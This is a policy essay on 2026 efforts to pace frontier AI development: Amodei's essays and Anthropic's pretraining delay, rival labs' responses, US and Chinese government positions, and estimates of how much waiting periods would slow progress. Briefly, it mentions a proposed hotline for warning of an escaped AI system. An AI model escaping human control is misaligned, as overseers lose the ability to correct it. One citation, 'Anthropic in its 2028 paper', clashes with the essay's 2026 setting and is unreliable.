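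- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress, and compared this with treaties that capped missile numbers but preserved each side's deterrent.

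In a passage quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. To lengthen that lead, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected such measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. Like Anthropic in its 2028 paper, he treats the compute advantage as a way to gain time.

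He wants "a year or two", which is longer than the lead he describes. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even a full 12-month lead would cover only the shorter end of that range, and using all of it would leave nothing in reserve. This shortfall would matter less if a follower takes longer to catch up than the raw lead suggests, as in Gan's model, or if a large compute advantage lets the leader recover quickly, as Parrack argues for Forethought.

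### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

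That condition would be hard for an outsider to apply. Amodei names no test result or level of risk that would change Anthropic's mind, and his fear of authoritarian states would remain even if Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic's concrete steps are easier to check. It delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

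Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen the wait. He would also let the government block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

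The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these steps would gain (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

| Step | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

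Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay adds only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep running the experiments that produce most of its progress.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays exceed the waits because the wait applies again to each new generation, but they are still modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing in proportion, delaying superintelligence by one year would take a wait of about six months for each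 AI model. The two sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic paused pretraining mainly to protect its models and improve their alignment, so the delay in capabilities may be the wrong measure of the pause. Six weeks spent on security could lengthen the American lead by making theft harder, although a follower can copy other things besides one company's weights.

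The delay could also hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, it would be risking almost half of that lead. Customers might have to wait six more weeks for a new model even if the company's research lost only a few days.

### How the other laboratories replied

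Musk, who now runs his AI business within SpaceX, wrote within about an hour of the September essay that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work. Berkowitz presents this as rare agreement among the four biggest laboratories.

Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and saying that companies could start on AI safety without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Neither admitting evaluators nor staying private limited the speed of OpenAI's research.

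The companies had not agreed on what they would slow. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) list several things a standard could limit, including what models can do, how much compute goes to research, and how a company divides its resources between new and existing systems. These limits would have very different effects. A company could delay a release and still use the model internally to build the next one, but a cap on research compute would slow that work directly.

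### The objection from Washington

The day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said AI companies should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was the most direct, saying that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China.

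This objection is strong against a permanent American halt, because China would eventually catch up, but weaker against a short pause. If China needs about a year to catch up, America could stop for a few months and still be ahead. China might also slow down if it had less to copy. Trump's remark also assumes that winning is worth nearly everything, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, even a leader with that much to gain holds back if its fear of losing control of AI is strong enough.

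Johnson and Amodei both rejected a moratorium, but they disagreed about whether companies should slow down at all and whether they could regulate themselves. The White House has accepted part of Amodei's plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research before it has an international agreement. Lifland writes that the country should do so as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

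Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes a year or two more of work would achieve a great deal, and a longer American lead might almost provide that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. No plausible lead over China is that long, so America's compute advantage could help it reach an agreement but could not replace one.

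A pause would be a more convincing signal than a promise because the leader would have to give something up. The pause would also have to be visible, and Chinese officials cannot see inside an American laboratory. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress may be tempted to speed up in secret. Embedded evaluators could help if China trusted them, but experts chosen by American companies might not be enough to convince it.

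The talks would have to be quick. The naval powers signed their treaty in February 1922, less than three months after Hughes made his offer. With a lead of three to nine months, America could probably pause for that long. But AI talks could take longer, because negotiators would also have to agree on how to inspect data centres, whereas battleships were easy to count.

### How China responded

China's government says it wants international rules for AI. In July, Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, later called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

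Chinese officials were hostile to Amodei's essay. Asked about it on September 14, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said everyone should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry responded to one executive's personal essay as if it were American policy. Stan reported that the ministry took it as more evidence that America wants to dominate AI.

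In the state-run Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's position contradictory, because he accepts that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but asks for measures to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

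As Xiang points out, Amodei needs export controls to lengthen the lead that would make a slowdown possible, but the same controls make his offer to cooperate look insincere. For a similar reason, Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's promise to share missile defence. Lifland's plan has the same problem if America keeps the controls during its pause, though China might take American restraint more seriously if America had actually stopped.

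These replies leave open whether China would accept some kind of slowdown. Guo objected to confrontation, and his quoted remarks did not address whether China would ever limit its own AI research. Leicht and Singer read the response as a rejection of slowing down, but they think it probably reflects current relations with America and that China's position could change as its companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

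### A hotline without a speed limit

Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in late September, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. Each government could use the hotline to warn the other about an escaped AI system, or to explain that an attack was an accident. That would make a crisis less dangerous, but it wouldn't limit how fast either government develops AI.

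The two leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On December 1, Lifland still wrote that the United States should try to negotiate a slowdown deal. IFP more modestly proposes using the official US–China dialogue on AI to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes could do similar technical work together. This would give negotiators some of the tools they need before either government agrees to slow down.

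### Compute sold between rivals

American developers already supply compute to their competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of AI chips from Google, whose DeepMind lab competes directly with it, to as many as one million, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The companies presented the deal in commercial terms, with Anthropic citing the chips' price and efficiency. Google gained a large customer, and because it owns part of Anthropic, it also profits if Anthropic succeeds.

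The deal shows that a developer can help a competitor obtain compute while still competing with it. But it is a poor model for the United States and China, because courts can enforce a contract between two American companies, and neither company has to fear that the other will use its AI to defeat it in a war. Google also did not ask Anthropic to slow down in return. Such a sale can even speed up frontier development, because chips that might have gone to less capable developers go to one of the leaders.

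### Who would pause, and on what condition

| Who | Stated condition | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to building AGI first | Never invoked the promise |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its safety measures fall behind its models | Gave up the promise to stop alone in 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It stops believing that it can build AI safely | Has not stopped, but delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |
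| OpenAI, 2026 | Supports pacing as models grow more capable | Paused model training after the Hugging Face breach |
| Google DeepMind and SpaceX | Their leaders endorsed pacing without naming a condition | Announced no slowdown in their replies to Amodei |
| US government | Rejects a slowdown that would cost it the lead over China | Backed voluntary oversight and a hotline |
| Chinese government | Wants joint governance, and named no condition for slowing down | Has announced no slowdown |

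The two real interruptions listed are both temporary. Only Anthropic's was a precaution, and neither company said it stopped because it had reached a particular lead over China.

### How much the statements are worth

Anthropic's critics think its warnings serve its business. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing frontier development would create a "moat" protecting the companies already at the frontier. Rules that kept developers in their current order would help Anthropic if it was in front, and limits on Chinese developers would weaken some of its cheapest competitors.

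On the night of the first essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that they wanted to capture their regulators or influence the election. Anthropic's later delay partly meets this challenge, because the company gave up time and moved staff while its rivals were free to continue. But a company could accept a delay of that size for its reputation, especially if it expected to lose only a few days of research.

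Commercial motives also don't make a warning false. A company that believed its product was dangerous would call for rules binding its competitors, and so would one that only wanted protection from them. The two would behave differently when caution hurt their own interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Mowshowitz also objects that the company's racing to stay in front encourages others to race. Amodei partly concedes this objection, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence over safety practices but also speeds up the field.

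Governments have reason to sound less flexible than they are when they are bargaining. Trump and the Chinese ministries spoke less than two weeks before the planned summit. If Trump had said that America might slow down anyway, he would have given away a concession that China might have traded something for. Chinese officials had a similar reason to attack export controls before discussing limits on their own research. The two governments' public refusals are therefore weak evidence of what either would accept in private, just as the laboratories' endorsements are weak evidence of how the laboratories would act under pressure.

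Anthropic faces a more informative test in January 2027, when it plans to begin the postponed training run. Its embedded evaluators will be able to judge whether the security and alignment work is finished. If that work is unfinished and a competitor is about to overtake Anthropic, a second delay would hurt the company far more than the first.
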